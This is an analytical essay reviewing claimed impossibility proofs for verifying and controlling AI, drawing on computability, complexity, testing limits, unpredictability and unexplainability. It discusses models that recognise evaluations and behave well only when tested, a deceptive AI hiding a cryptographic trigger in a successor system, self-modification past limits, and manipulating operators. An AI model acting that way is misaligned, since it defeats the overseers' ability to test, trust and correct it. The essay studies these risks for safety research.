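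The journal version also proposes giving the system a reason to stop, through the utility function

U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t),

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a cost that keeps rising with time until it exceeds every possible reward. Melo and colleagues say that this mathematically guarantees halting. They compare a system without such a cost to the enchanted broom in the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, which goes on fetching water until it causes a flood. But the formula guarantees nothing unless the system actually maximizes U, and whether a model pursues the objective its designers chose is the inner alignment problem again. A counter outside the model does not have this weakness.

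Their claim that alignment becomes decidable once a system always halts is correct when inputs have a fixed length, as in the networks they describe. If an input has L bits, a checker can in principle try all 2^L possibilities. But the claim is not true in general. Programs like N always halt, yet no checker can decide for every such program whether all its answers are harmless.

The filter avoids this difficulty because it judges only the outputs the system actually produces. But like the monitor around HaltHarm, it could miss harm done through a series of steps that each look harmless. Someone also has to write the judge, and Melo and colleagues consider this the main practical difficulty.

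### The reply that real computers are finite

As with the harming problem, exact questions about the behavior of one real computer are decidable in principle, because its memory is finite. This is true even if the computer keeps receiving new input. A checker could map which states lead to which others under every possible input, then look for a route to a forbidden state.

Melo and colleagues respond that people would need a much larger computer to establish the properties of the first, a still larger one to establish the properties of the second, and so on without end. This regress does not follow, because the larger computer could run a short search program that people could prove correct on paper without examining every state of the computer.

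A better response is that a system may be finite at every moment and still have no fixed limit on its size. An AI might move to a larger computer or rent more memory, and a certificate for the old hardware would not cover the new hardware. Gumbau Mezquita makes this kind of argument in his June 2026 paper, using a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950.

### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

The theorem is about finite structures, which are finite sets of objects with relations among them, such as computers and the links between them. A first-order sentence makes a claim about the objects using their relations, words such as "and" and "not", and the phrases "for every object" and "there is an object". One example is "every computer has a link to some other computer". A program can check whether this is true of a given finite network by going through the computers one by one.

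Trakhtenbrot asked about all finite structures at once. He proved that no algorithm can determine, for every first-order sentence, whether it is true in all of them. (The language must include at least one relation between pairs of objects.)

The proof again uses the halting problem. For any Turing machine M, one can write a sentence φ_M that describes a run of M as an ordered series of steps that begins in M's starting state, follows M's rules and ends with M halting. If M halts, its run gives a finite structure in which φ_M is true. If M never halts, "not φ_M" is true in every finite structure. An algorithm that could tell whether a sentence is true in every finite structure would therefore solve the halting problem.

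If a sentence is false in some finite structure, a program that checks every structure with one object, then two, then three, and so on will eventually find a counterexample. If the sentence is true in all finite structures, this search never ends, and no other procedure can eventually confirm every such sentence.

| Question | Can one algorithm always answer it? |
|---|---|
| Is a sentence true in one given finite structure? | Yes |
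| Is it true in every structure with at most *n* objects? | Yes |
| Is it true in every finite structure, whatever its size? | No |

Gumbau Mezquita treats each possible hardware configuration as a finite structure and argues that no algorithm can certify safety across all of them. He therefore objects that Melo and colleagues' restriction to finite, halting machines does not remove the difficulty, because a system that modifies itself may change into any other finite configuration.

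The theorem rules out a method that works for every sentence. It leaves open whether people can prove a particular safety property for all sizes, just as programmers can prove that a sorting program works on lists of every length. The theorem also stops applying if the hardware has any maximum size, because only finitely many essentially different structures are then possible. Melo and colleagues did not propose to certify a system on all possible hardware. Their system has a limit on how long it can run, and Gumbau Mezquita's objection matters only if the system can escape that limit by changing itself.

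### Certificates for systems that change

Gumbau Mezquita treats self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor. He uses Rice's theorem to prove that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the program and its successor have the same status, safe or unsafe. He infers that people can certify lasting safety only for a system whose function has stopped changing, which he considers a narrow AI and no longer a general one.

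This inference is too strong. The theorem assumes that Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and designers could choose a rule that never does. For example, if the *k*th version of a program prints the first *k* digits of π, the program's function changes at every step, yet it is easy to prove that every version is harmless. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that his theorem may not apply if designers allow only a small, fixed set of modifications. He says they would sacrifice some capacity for self-improvement, but doesn't show how much.

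Gumbau Mezquita also argues that one AI cannot solve the problem by supervising another. He says an adequate supervisor must be able to represent everything the first system might do, so it must itself be a general AI, which people would then have to certify. But a supervisor can be much simpler than the system it checks if that system has to supply proofs. He describes such an arrangement himself, called proof-carrying code, in which the AI must attach a proof of safety to each action and a fast, simple checker verifies the proof. He objects that the AI could not take safe actions whose proofs are too complex. This is the same loss of completeness as with the blocking checker described earlier.

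His last main theorem concerns checkers that observe a system's behavior on a finite set of test inputs. For any such checker that approves a system when all the observed behavior is correct, he constructs a series of systems that behave correctly on those inputs and wrongly on all others, and the checker approves them all. This is a good reason not to treat a perfect test score as proof of safety, but the theorem does not cover a checker that reads the program's code.

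## Arguments that alignment can never be certified

Two arguments against certifying alignment apply even when a question about a system's safety is decidable. One is that answering it would take too long, and the other is that testers only ever see a small part of what a system might do.

### The cost of checking

Complexity theory classifies problems by how quickly the time or memory a computer needs to solve them grows with their size. A problem is tractable if the time grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, such as the square or the cube (polynomial time). If the time grows exponentially, even fairly small problems become impractical to solve. For example, a checker that had to try every combination of 100 yes-or-no inputs would need about 10^30 steps.

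The standard example of a hard problem is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a formula built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not" can be made true by some setting of the variables. Finding such a setting may take a very long time, but checking one is quick. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers can be checked quickly in this way. Satisfiability is NP-complete, which means that it is in NP and that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved this conjecture, which is written P ≠ NP.

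The class coNP is the counterpart of NP and contains the problems whose "no" answers can be checked quickly. Deciding whether a formula is true under every setting of its variables is coNP-complete. One counterexample proves a "no", but a "yes" may have no short proof. Whether a system is safe on every input is a question of the same form.

EXPSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory. Mathematicians have proved, not just conjectured, that no polynomial-time method solves them.

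### Neural networks and transformers

These classes matter for AI because a neural network can do the work of a formula. In a ReLU network, each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. With 1 for true and 0 for false, such units can compute:

- not x = 1 − x
- x and y = max(0, x + y − 1)
- x or y = 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y)

Anyone can turn a Boolean formula into a ReLU network of similar size that outputs 1 exactly when its inputs make the formula true. If an output of 1 is harmful, checking whether the network can ever do harm means checking whether the formula is satisfiable. In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved that checking ReLU networks is NP-complete even for simple linear rules and bounded inputs. They also introduced Reluplex, a program that carries out such checks.

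In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao proves the coNP version by turning a formula into a policy (a rule that assigns an output to each input) that is safe if and only if the formula is always true. Yao also claims that the result holds when people tolerate some errors, but the theorem requires the tolerance to be smaller than the lowest nonzero error rate the system could have. If inputs have *m* bits and are all equally likely, a single bad input gives an error rate of 2^−*m*, so a tolerance below that allows no errors. Yao argues that a tolerance of one in a billion falls within the intractable range for any sufficiently complex system. However, the range shrinks as *m* grows, and one in a billion is already outside it for 30-bit inputs.

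Transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, may be even harder to check. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified kind in which each attention step selects a single position in the text, whereas ordinary language models combine information from many positions. It proves that deciding whether such a transformer accepts any input is EXPSPACE-complete. If "accepting" an input stands for giving a forbidden response, this is a safety check for whether any input can produce one.

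The proof relies on small transformers' ability to check very long counts. For each number *n*, Bergsträßer and colleagues describe a transformer whose size grows only polynomially with *n*, but whose shortest accepted input has at least 2^(2^*n*) symbols. For *n* = 10, that is more than 10^308 symbols, so nobody would ever find the input by trying shorter ones first.

Nobody could give a real language model such an input either, because its context window limits the input's length. If that limit is not vastly larger than the model itself, anyone can check a proposed forbidden input by running the model on it, so the question is back in NP. Bergsträßer and colleagues also prove that the problem is probably easier for transformers with a more restricted form of attention, though it may still take exponential time. They suggest looking for other kinds of transformer that cannot encode large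 counters, and leave the succinctness of transformers with ordinary (softmax) attention to future work. They say that practical verification tools have made substantial progress on feed-forward networks, but that transformers remain largely out of reach.

### Hard cases and designed systems

These theorems are all worst-case results. They show that every checker is slow on some systems (assuming P ≠ NP for the first two), but not that it is slow on a system somebody wants to use. Gumbau Mezquita's result for a fixed system is also worst-case. He proves that checking such a system is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

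Chip designers routinely solve satisfiability problems with many thousands of variables, because formulas that describe real chips have regularities that solvers can exploit. Agarwal (2026) notes in *No Certificate for Alignment* that Reluplex and its successors are similarly practical for components of moderate size, such as embedded controllers. Engineers who want a verifiable system can keep its networks small, limit their inputs, or train them so that fast methods give useful bounds. The theorems don't rule this out, but nobody has shown that it would work for a system as capable as a large language model.

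Yao replies that advanced AI should be judged by the worst case, because a powerful optimizer with bad goals will look for edge cases and exploit them. This is a good reason to care about a system's worst inputs. But the theorems are about the systems whose safety is hardest to determine, and exploiting unusual inputs does not make a system one of them.

Someone could make an AI system hard to verify by hiding something in it. Yao describes a policy whose catastrophic behavior depends on a secret cryptographic key, so verifying its safety is as hard as breaking the cryptography. A deceptive AI that helped write its successor might include a trigger like this. Developers who let an AI they don't trust design the next system therefore can't assume that the new system will be easy to check.

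Großmann defends worst-case analysis more simply, arguing that a general guarantee has to hold in rare and difficult cases too. This is correct for a procedure that must be able to certify any system, but developers may only need to certify their own. He also cites a proof by Ball and colleagues that efficient filters outside a model are limited in what they can catch.

### Whether catastrophic failures are everywhere

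In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao also argues that safe systems are almost impossible to find because the set of safe policies has measure zero, so a policy chosen at random would be safe with probability zero. As evidence, Yao sampled 50,000 random linear policies and found that 186 of them (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%. A set of measure zero would almost certainly have produced none. Yao states in the proof that a small change to a network's parameters can always make it unsafe, but this is true only of networks near the boundary between safe and unsafe. If a network's outputs stay well away from the danger level on a bounded set of inputs, a small enough change leaves it safe.

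*On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (Yao, 2025) makes the stronger claim that catastrophic failures are dense among the inputs of any useful neural network. A universal approximator is a system, such as a neural network with enough units, that can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. Yao argues that almost all functions are full of catastrophic points, so a system that can approximate all functions must have such points too.

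This does not follow. A type of network that can approximate every continuous function can also approximate a constant one, which has no catastrophes. The range of functions that networks of that type can compute does not determine which function a particular trained network computes. Yao's probability argument concerns a randomly chosen network, but developers train their networks and choose which ones to use.

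The premise about functions is also mistaken. Yao bases it on work by the mathematician Hassler Whitney, but Whitney proved in 1955 that the singular points of a typical smooth map from one plane to another lie only along certain curves, so they are not dense.

For ReLU networks, Yao treats every boundary where a unit switches on or off as a catastrophe, even though the output does not jump there. For example, max(0, x) has a boundary at 0, but moving x from −0.01 to 0.01 changes the output by only 0.01. Yao calculates that a safe network could have a complexity of at most about 2.8 × 10^−5, measured in neurons or parameters. Even a network with one neuron would be too complex, which suggests that the definition of catastrophe is too broad. The formula behind this figure also makes catastrophes more common as the disturbance to the input gets smaller. A smaller disturbance should be less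 likely to cross a boundary, as it is in another of Yao's formulas.

Yao has better evidence in adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. They show that many models are fragile in ways that ordinary tests miss. Yao concedes that a random input is unlikely to trigger a catastrophe and that the danger comes from adversarial or unfamiliar inputs. This is a reasonable concern about current models, but much weaker than a proof about every useful network.

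### What a finite set of tests can establish

The argument from finite evidence would apply even with unlimited computation. Agarwal presents it as a theorem that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable, because a verifier that finishes in polynomial time can test only finitely many inputs.

1. Let S be the set of inputs that the verifier tries.
2. By assumption, there are two systems that give the same outputs on everything in S, although one is aligned and the other is not.
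3. The verifier gets the same evidence about both systems, so it must give them the same verdict.
4. If it approves both, it is not sound. If it rejects both, it is not complete.

Agarwal illustrates this with a system that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than θ, and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but they differ only on inputs between those two values, so tests elsewhere cannot tell them apart. Any *n* tests leave a gap at least 1/(*n* + 1) wide, and the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems might lie inside it.

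However, a tester who knows the boundary is 0.05 can separate the two systems with a single test at x = 0.05. Agarwal's bound assumes that somebody places the boundary after the tester has chosen the tests. The proof also assumes that the verifier learns about a system only by trying inputs, even though Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself. A verifier that can read θ doesn't need any tests.

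For the same reason, Agarwal is wrong to claim that the theorem would hold for every verifier even if P = NP. If P = NP, a verifier that read the weights of a ReLU network could quickly determine whether the network obeys a given linear rule. The theorem is therefore a worst-case result about testing a network without reading its weights.

Agarwal also reports an experiment with a small network with two inputs and 32 hidden units. The network was supposed to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region. Interval bound propagation, a fast method that calculates a guaranteed lower limit on the output, could certify only up to 49% of the region. Agarwal interprets this as the gap that the theorem predicts, but the experiment shows the weakness of one fast method on a problem that is easy to solve exactly. The 32 units divide the plane into at most 529 pieces, and the network is linear on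 each piece, so a program could check the whole region exactly by calculating the output at the corners of the pieces.

A finite number of tests can prove something about infinitely many inputs if the testers know enough about the design. Suppose a controller has one input between 0 and 1, and its designers have made sure that its output can never change more than twice as fast as its input. They test it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and find that every output is more than 0.01 below the danger level. Every input is within 0.005 of one they tested, so its output differs by at most 0.01 and can't reach the danger level. Agarwal's assumption that untested inputs could always change the verdict excludes systems like this. The method soon becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows, though, because an equally fine grid for ten inputs would need about 10^20 tests.

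Agarwal accepts that a verification method can have any two of soundness, completeness and tractability. Exact solvers are sound and complete but may be slow. Bound propagation is sound and fast, but gives certificates only for a limited range of inputs. Ensuring that real inputs stay within this range may be harder than the verification. Benchmarks and red-teaming (attempts to provoke bad behavior) are fast and widely applicable, but a misaligned system may pass them.

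### Rival hypotheses that fit every test

The philosopher Marcus Arvan argues in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Scientific American, 2025) that no amount of research could show that a language model is aligned. The article summarizes a proof from his paper *Interpretability and Alignment Are Fool's Errands*, published in the journal *AI & Society*.

Arvan compares two rules that a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then to lie in order to achieve its goals. All the data from before that date fit both rules equally well. The date has now passed, but any future date would do just as well. His argument can be put as follows:

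1. Researchers can observe a model in only a tiny fraction of the situations it might face.
2. Whatever they observe, infinitely many misaligned rules fit the observations as well as an aligned rule does.
3. Therefore no observations can show that the model has learned an aligned rule.
4. Therefore nobody can reliably align a model.

The example resembles a puzzle the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in the 1950s. Something is "grue" if it is examined before a certain future date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two hypotheses imply different colors for emeralds not examined before that date.

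Hardly anyone concludes from this that the next emerald's color is unpredictable. Evidence can support a belief without ruling out every alternative. When two hypotheses predict the same observations, those observations don't change their relative odds, but people may have had good reason to think one far more likely from the start. For example, nothing known about emeralds would make their color depend on when somebody looks at them. Observations also count against many other hypotheses, such as that half of all emeralds are red. So step 3 is true only if "show" means "prove", and step 4 also needs the premise that nobody may rely on a model without proof.

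Statistics can make this support precise. If testers draw *n* test inputs at random from the situations a model will face and it passes every test, they can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion would therefore require about three billion tests. Even that rate may not be safe enough. Yao points out that a system making 1,000 decisions a second would fail about every 11.6 days at one failure per billion decisions. But passing the tests would still provide a probabilistic guarantee, and Brcic and Yampolskiy agree that such guarantees are attainable.

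Yao also asks too much of evidence in the "Enumeration Paradox." People use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules for behaving well in the real world. Yao argues that a model can learn to be safe only from examples that cover all of those rules, and that nobody could produce such examples without the list. But machine learning is meant to generalize from incomplete examples. A model can learn to recognize handwriting it has never seen without being given a complete set of rules. A model trained to be safe may generalize wrongly, which is a real risk, but the paradox does not prove that it must.

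Arvan applies his argument both to behavioral tests and to interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a neural network. The argument is weaker against interpretability research, because evidence about how a system works can rule out rival hypotheses that no behavioral test could. For example, a program with no clock and no information about the date cannot change its behavior on a particular day. But researchers understand only parts of today's large language models, and such a model might infer the date from what people write to it.

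### Systems that recognize tests

The comparison with emeralds also has a serious weakness, because an emerald cannot tell when someone is examining it. If an AI can tell when it is being tested, its behavior during tests may be a poor guide to its behavior in use, however many tests it passes.

Arvan points out that a model with bad goals would have a reason to hide them until it could act on them. The hypothesis that a model behaves well only during tests is therefore much less arbitrary than the hypothesis that it behaves well only until a particular midnight. Training may even encourage this, because it rewards what a model does while its developers are evaluating it.

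*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) calls a hypothesis about a model verifiable under a given type of evaluation if no rival hypothesis predicts the same distribution of results. If the model always recognizes the evaluation, the hypotheses "it is aligned" and "it behaves well only in evaluations" predict the same results, so repeating the evaluation cannot distinguish them.

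Tests provide much weaker evidence when a model recognizes most of them as tests, even if it misses some. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests. If they were a fair sample of real use, the testers could be about 95% confident that its failure rate was below 0.3%. But if the model recognized 990 of them as tests, only the other ten show how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real. Ten passes rule out only failure rates above about 26% with the same confidence.

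Some experimental evidence suggests that awareness of evaluation affects results. Großmann cites a 2026 study by Deckenbach and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on texts that describe evaluation procedures. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that such knowledge can make a model look safer than it is. Kale and colleagues, also in 2026, found that monitoring becomes less reliable when AI agents know they are being monitored. Both findings give testers a reason to doubt that a model's test results are a fair sample of its behavior, though neither shows that the models had hidden goals.

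Testers can respond by making tests harder to tell apart from real use, checking what models do after release, or looking inside the network for signs that a model has recognized a test. These methods can make the sample more representative, but they cannot cover every situation. Arvan notes that no language model has ever had power over humanity, so no safety test has shown what one would do with it. Researchers can only simulate such situations or extrapolate from less dangerous ones.

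Arvan nevertheless thinks people can get "adequately aligned" behavior from AI the way they get it from each other, through police, military and social practices that reward good behavior and deter bad behavior. He therefore argues against claims to know what a model has learned, but does not conclude that people cannot control what it does. His proof does not address whether such practices would restrain a system far more capable than the people enforcing them.

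## The argument from unpredictability

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that nobody can fully predict a superintelligence, and that this makes a perfectly safe AI impossible. The argument is a few sentences long and depends mainly on the definition of "superintelligence". It does not need the halting problem or Rice's theorem.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy calls an intelligent system unpredictable if people who know its final goals still cannot always predict exactly which actions it will take to achieve them. His proof, which he repeats in his 2022 paper on controllability, goes as follows.

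1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Anyone who can predict its decisions can make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as intelligent as it is.
4. By definition, a superintelligence is more intelligent than any person.
5. Premises 2 to 4 contradict the supposition, so no person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.

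Even if every premise is true, the argument shows only that a person cannot predict some of the system's decisions. It has to start by supposing that a person can predict all or nearly all of the decisions, because predicting a few would not make anyone as intelligent as the system. The decisions that a person cannot predict may not be the dangerous ones, and many others may be easy to predict. For example, a beginner can predict a strong chess player's move when only one move is legal.

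Yampolskiy acknowledges that unpredictability does not rule out statistical predictions that are better than chance. He concludes that people can still work towards "Safer AI" because they can predict some things about the systems they design. In their survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy mark the proof as "not rigorous" and ask what definition of "superhuman" it uses. They add that the proof does not exclude imperfect predictions that are precise enough to be useful, and they leave open how much predictability would be sufficient.

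### From predicting to matching

Premise 2 seems obvious in chess. *Vinge's Principle*, a page on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well by making the same moves. But the page limits the principle to domains too complicated for perfect play, and to people predicting without a machine's help. In tic-tac-toe, where people can learn perfect play, greater intelligence gives no advantage.

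The restriction to unaided people matters more for control. Somebody with a copy of Deep Blue can predict its next move perfectly by giving the copy the position on the board, but without the copy would play no better than before. If the copy's skill doesn't count as the person's own, premise 3 is false. If it does count, premise 4 is false, because a person with a copy of a superintelligence is then as intelligent as the superintelligence.

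In practice, running a copy shows what the system will do only for the inputs the copy receives, and a system that acts in the world will receive inputs nobody has in advance. The copy may also be as dangerous as the original, so people would need a way to contain it.

A predictor may also have more time than the system it predicts. A reader commenting on Arbital's page points out that a person could work through Deep Blue's calculations with pencil and paper. Deep Blue examined up to about 200 million positions a second, so a person who spent one minute on each position would need about 380 years to reproduce one second of its play. Whether this person is as intelligent as Deep Blue depends on whether intelligence includes speed, which Yampolskiy does not specify in his proof. Slow prediction can still be useful if operators can pause a system between decisions, but pauses lasting centuries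 would be impractical.

People often need to answer only a coarse question about what a system will do. A beginner can confidently and correctly predict that Deep Blue will not give away its queen for nothing, but this prediction would not help the beginner play like Deep Blue.

People can also recognize a good answer that they could not have found. Most people would need several minutes to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but they can check in seconds that 83 × 97 is correct. If they ask a reliable program for the factors, they cannot predict which numbers it will give, but they can predict that the numbers will pass this check. Similarly, operators who approve or reject a system's proposals have to judge each proposal, not predict it.

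Reviewing a system's proposal helps only if people can judge it. Yampolskiy quotes Arbital's description of a system that wins with options people "wouldn't understand even if we caught a glimpse of them in advance". Seeing that system's plan would not help, because people could not understand it. This is a separate argument from the claim that people cannot predict the system.

Unpredictability also has causes other than greater intelligence. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a system less competent than a human might still surprise people by searching options they find hard to think about. Brcic and Yampolskiy cite a theorem about games in which players are uncertain about each other's payoffs. Even equally intelligent, perfectly rational players can be impossible to predict in such games, because each player's decisions influence how the others behave.

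### Vingean uncertainty

A spectator who cannot name a strong chess player's next move may still predict who will win. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing "Mr. G", a grandmaster who is not a contender for world champion. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart, so in any given position he would guess the same move for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player is a prediction that Kasparov will probably win.

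His second example has no opponent. A friend drives him to the airport through a city he does not know. He cannot predict which way the friend will turn at any intersection, but he can predict that they will arrive in time for his flight. For that, he needs to know only that the friend wants to get him there, drives competently and knows the city.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes a state of mind in which people become less confident about a system's exact actions as they come to think it more intelligent, but more confident about the final result. It is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. His editor rejected it, telling him that neither he nor anyone else could write such a story.

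Arbital uses a chess example to distinguish predicting a program's moves from predicting the outcome of the game. Suppose that a spectator assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and that a second program, RandomBlue, chooses its moves at random with exactly those probabilities. In any single position, the spectator has the same expectations about both programs' next moves. But the spectator expects Deep Blue to win far more often, because it chooses its moves in order to win. A move that seemed unlikely is probably a good one that the spectator missed if Deep Blue makes it, but probably a blunder if RandomBlue does.

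Yampolskiy illustrates Vingean uncertainty with the developers of Deep Blue, who did not know which move it would make on each turn, only that it would try to win. He thinks the developers of a general AI will likewise know its ultimate goals but not its plan, and that this has serious consequences for safety.

Their position may be worse. The spectator knows that Kasparov wants to win and has seen his record. If the driver secretly wanted Yudkowsky to miss his flight, the first few turns might look the same, and the prediction that they would reach the airport would be wrong. Under Vingean uncertainty, people can predict that a capable system will achieve its goals, but they can predict the outcome only as well as they know those goals.

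### Which predictions control needs

People might try to predict three different things about a system, and Yampolskiy's proof concerns only its individual actions.

| What people predict | Chess program | Drive to the airport |
|---|---|---|
| Each action | Its next move | The next turn |
| The outcome | It will win | The car will arrive in time |
| That a forbidden action will not occur | It will not knock over the board | The driver will not mount the sidewalk |

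Controlling a system does not require predicting each of its actions, unless one defines control that way, as Haider does. A reader's comment on *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of a thermostat set to 20°C. Nobody can predict exactly when it will turn the heating on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. But it keeps the room close to 20°C, which is all its owner wants to control, and it can do so only by responding to conditions the owner cannot foresee.

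Control requires some ability to predict outcomes, but that ability is not enough. A beginner playing Deep Blue can predict with great confidence that they will lose, and still has no control over the result. Yampolskiy quotes a reply to Vinge in which Bostrom argues that some things about a world with superintelligence are predictable, such as that it would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. That forecast could be correct whether or not people had any influence over the spread. To control a system, people need to be able to predict whether the outcome will be one they want, and to change the system if it won't be.

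People can predict that a system will reach a good outcome without knowing how it will get there. Yampolskiy points out that there are infinitely many ways to reach any desirable state of the world, most of them unsafe or with harmful side effects. For example, a driver could reach the airport on time by driving on the sidewalk. People therefore also need to predict that the system will not do certain things along the way.

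Such a prediction can be easy even when the system is far better at its task than the predictor. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it will not knock the board over. The novice can know this without understanding chess, because the program has no arm.

Yampolskiy's proof does not rule out predictions of this kind, since knowing that the program will not knock over the board does not let anyone play as well as it does. The proof does limit how many such predictions a person can make, because someone who could predict, for every possible action, whether a superintelligence would take it could also predict what it would do next. But control requires correct predictions only about the actions that people want to forbid.

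These answers are harder to justify when a system can do more than move chess pieces. The Arbital material that Yampolskiy quotes has arguments on both sides. People know the rules of chemistry precisely enough to be confident that no intelligence, however great, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. They understand human psychology much less well, and have often found surprising ways to exploit it. People in the 10th century also could not have foreseen what people in the 20th would be able to do, although both had the same kind of brain. These arguments suggest that people can rely on a prohibition when a well-understood physical limit enforces it, but should have much less confidence in one such as "it will never manipulate its operators".

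### Computational irreducibility

A separate argument is based on computational irreducibility, and it applies even if the system is no more intelligent than its predictor. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is, in effect, to go through all the same steps. By contrast, a planet's orbit in the idealized case of one planet and one star is reducible, because a formula gives the planet's position at any future date.

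Wolfram (2023), in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, argues that if the behavior of an AI or its environment is computationally irreducible, no set of rules can guarantee that the AI will "never do anything bad", and unintended consequences are always possible. He argues that the only systematic way to avoid them is to make the AI reducible, which means giving up the full power of computation.

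Wolfram derives irreducibility from his Principle of Computational Equivalence, the broad hypothesis that all systems whose behavior is not obviously simple can perform equally sophisticated computations. Complexity theory has a proven result in the same spirit, the time hierarchy theorem. It shows that a computer can solve some problems in a given number of steps, but no program can solve them in substantially fewer.

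It is less clear whether the argument applies to current AI. Wolfram himself wrote in March 2023 that an ordinary neural network, in which data passes through once, is too "shallow" to be irreducible. He suspected that ChatGPT could in principle perform any computation by feeding its own text back into itself, but that in practice its computations were almost all shallow. Models released since then often produce much longer chains of reasoning before they answer.

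Irreducibility also does not prevent people from predicting a system by running a copy of it, either on a faster computer or before the real system acts. Wolfram concedes that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", meaning particular features that people can predict, such as "The leftmost cell will always be black".

Rule 30, a simple program that Wolfram studied in the 1980s, has this feature. It starts with a row of white cells containing one black cell and calculates each new row from the one above. If a cell's upper-left neighbor is white, the cell becomes black when the cell directly above it or the one to the upper right is black. If its upper-left neighbor is black, the cell becomes black only when both of the others are white. With 1 for black and 0 for white, the first five rows are:

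```
    1
   111
  11001
 1101111
110010001
```

The middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and continues with no known regularity. Nobody knows a real shortcut for finding its later cells, though nobody has proved that there isn't one. But the leftmost cell of the pattern is black in every row. In each new row, the cell just beyond the old left edge has white cells above it and to its upper left and a black cell to its upper right, so the rule makes it black. This argument covers every row, including rows that no computer will ever reach.

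A bound on behavior can be just as easy to prove. Suppose a medical pump reads one new cell of the middle column every hour, and gives the patient 1 ml of a drug if the cell is black and nothing if it is white. As far as anyone knows, an engineer would have to work through the earlier rows to find out whether the pump will give the drug in the ten-thousandth hour. But the engineer can tell immediately that the pump will never give more than 24 ml in a day. If 24 ml a day is safe, the pump cannot cause an overdose, however irregular its behavior. It might still give the patient too little, and ruling that out would require a different proof.

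Physical processes can also have unpredictable steps and a predictable outcome. The research group AI Impacts calculates that the uncertainty in a pinball's position grows about fivefold with each collision. After 12 bounces, an atom-sized error is as large as the disks the ball bounces off, so no intelligence could predict its path any further. Yet the ball eventually falls into the hole at the bottom, as a comment on *Belief in Intelligence* points out. Yampolskiy also cites the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some irreducible processes become predictable when described on a larger scale.

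A superintelligence is a harder case than these examples in one respect, because unlike a pinball, it could look for ways around a prediction. A contributor to Edge's *What Scientific Concept Would Improve Everybody's Cognitive Toolkit?* (2011) argues that anyone who could predict their own actions could deliberately do something else. An AI that learned what its operators expected could do the same, but only where it had a choice. If it controlled when the pump ran and could not alter the pump itself, it could defy a prediction about the next hour but could not exceed 24 ml in a day.

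The features that Wolfram concedes people can predict may not include safety. Designers have to build the system so that its safety is predictable, which may make it less useful. In an interview reproduced in *Steven Wolfram on AI Alignment*, Wolfram describes hesitating before letting a language model run its own code on his computer, because it might log into his accounts and send emails. He could forbid it to modify any file, but then it could not do many of the things he wanted.

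## The argument from unexplainability and incomprehensibility

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a superintelligence will make some decisions that nobody can explain to a human both accurately and understandably. He presents this as a pair of impossibility results and repeats them in his 2022 paper on controllability. If he is right, people who cannot predict a system's decisions cannot always rely on asking it to explain each one before they let it act.

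### The two definitions

Unexplainability means that some decisions of an intelligent system have no explanation that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. Incomprehensibility means that for some decisions, no human can completely understand any 100% accurate explanation. The definitions overlap almost entirely, because an accurate explanation that no human can understand does not count as comprehensible under the first. Incomprehensibility differs mainly in that it concerns the listener's ability to understand an explanation rather than the AI's ability to produce one.

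Because both definitions refer only to "certain decisions", a single unexplainable decision would satisfy them. Yampolskiy expects AI systems to range from completely explainable, like a tic-tac-toe program, to completely unexplainable. But he ends with a much stronger claim, that no non-trivial explanation can be both accurate and understandable. One of his own examples counts against this claim. A chess program might explain why it gave up its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. If the opponent has only a few possible replies at each step, a good player can follow the whole explanation, which proves that the move was right.

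### Accuracy and simplicity

Yampolskiy's main argument is that explanations become less accurate as they become simpler. He imagines a neural network that approves or refuses loans using 100 facts about each applicant. An explanation that listed all 100 facts and every weight in the network would be accurate but useless, because it would be a copy of the network. An explanation that mentioned only the two most important facts would be easy to understand but inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and might have changed the result.

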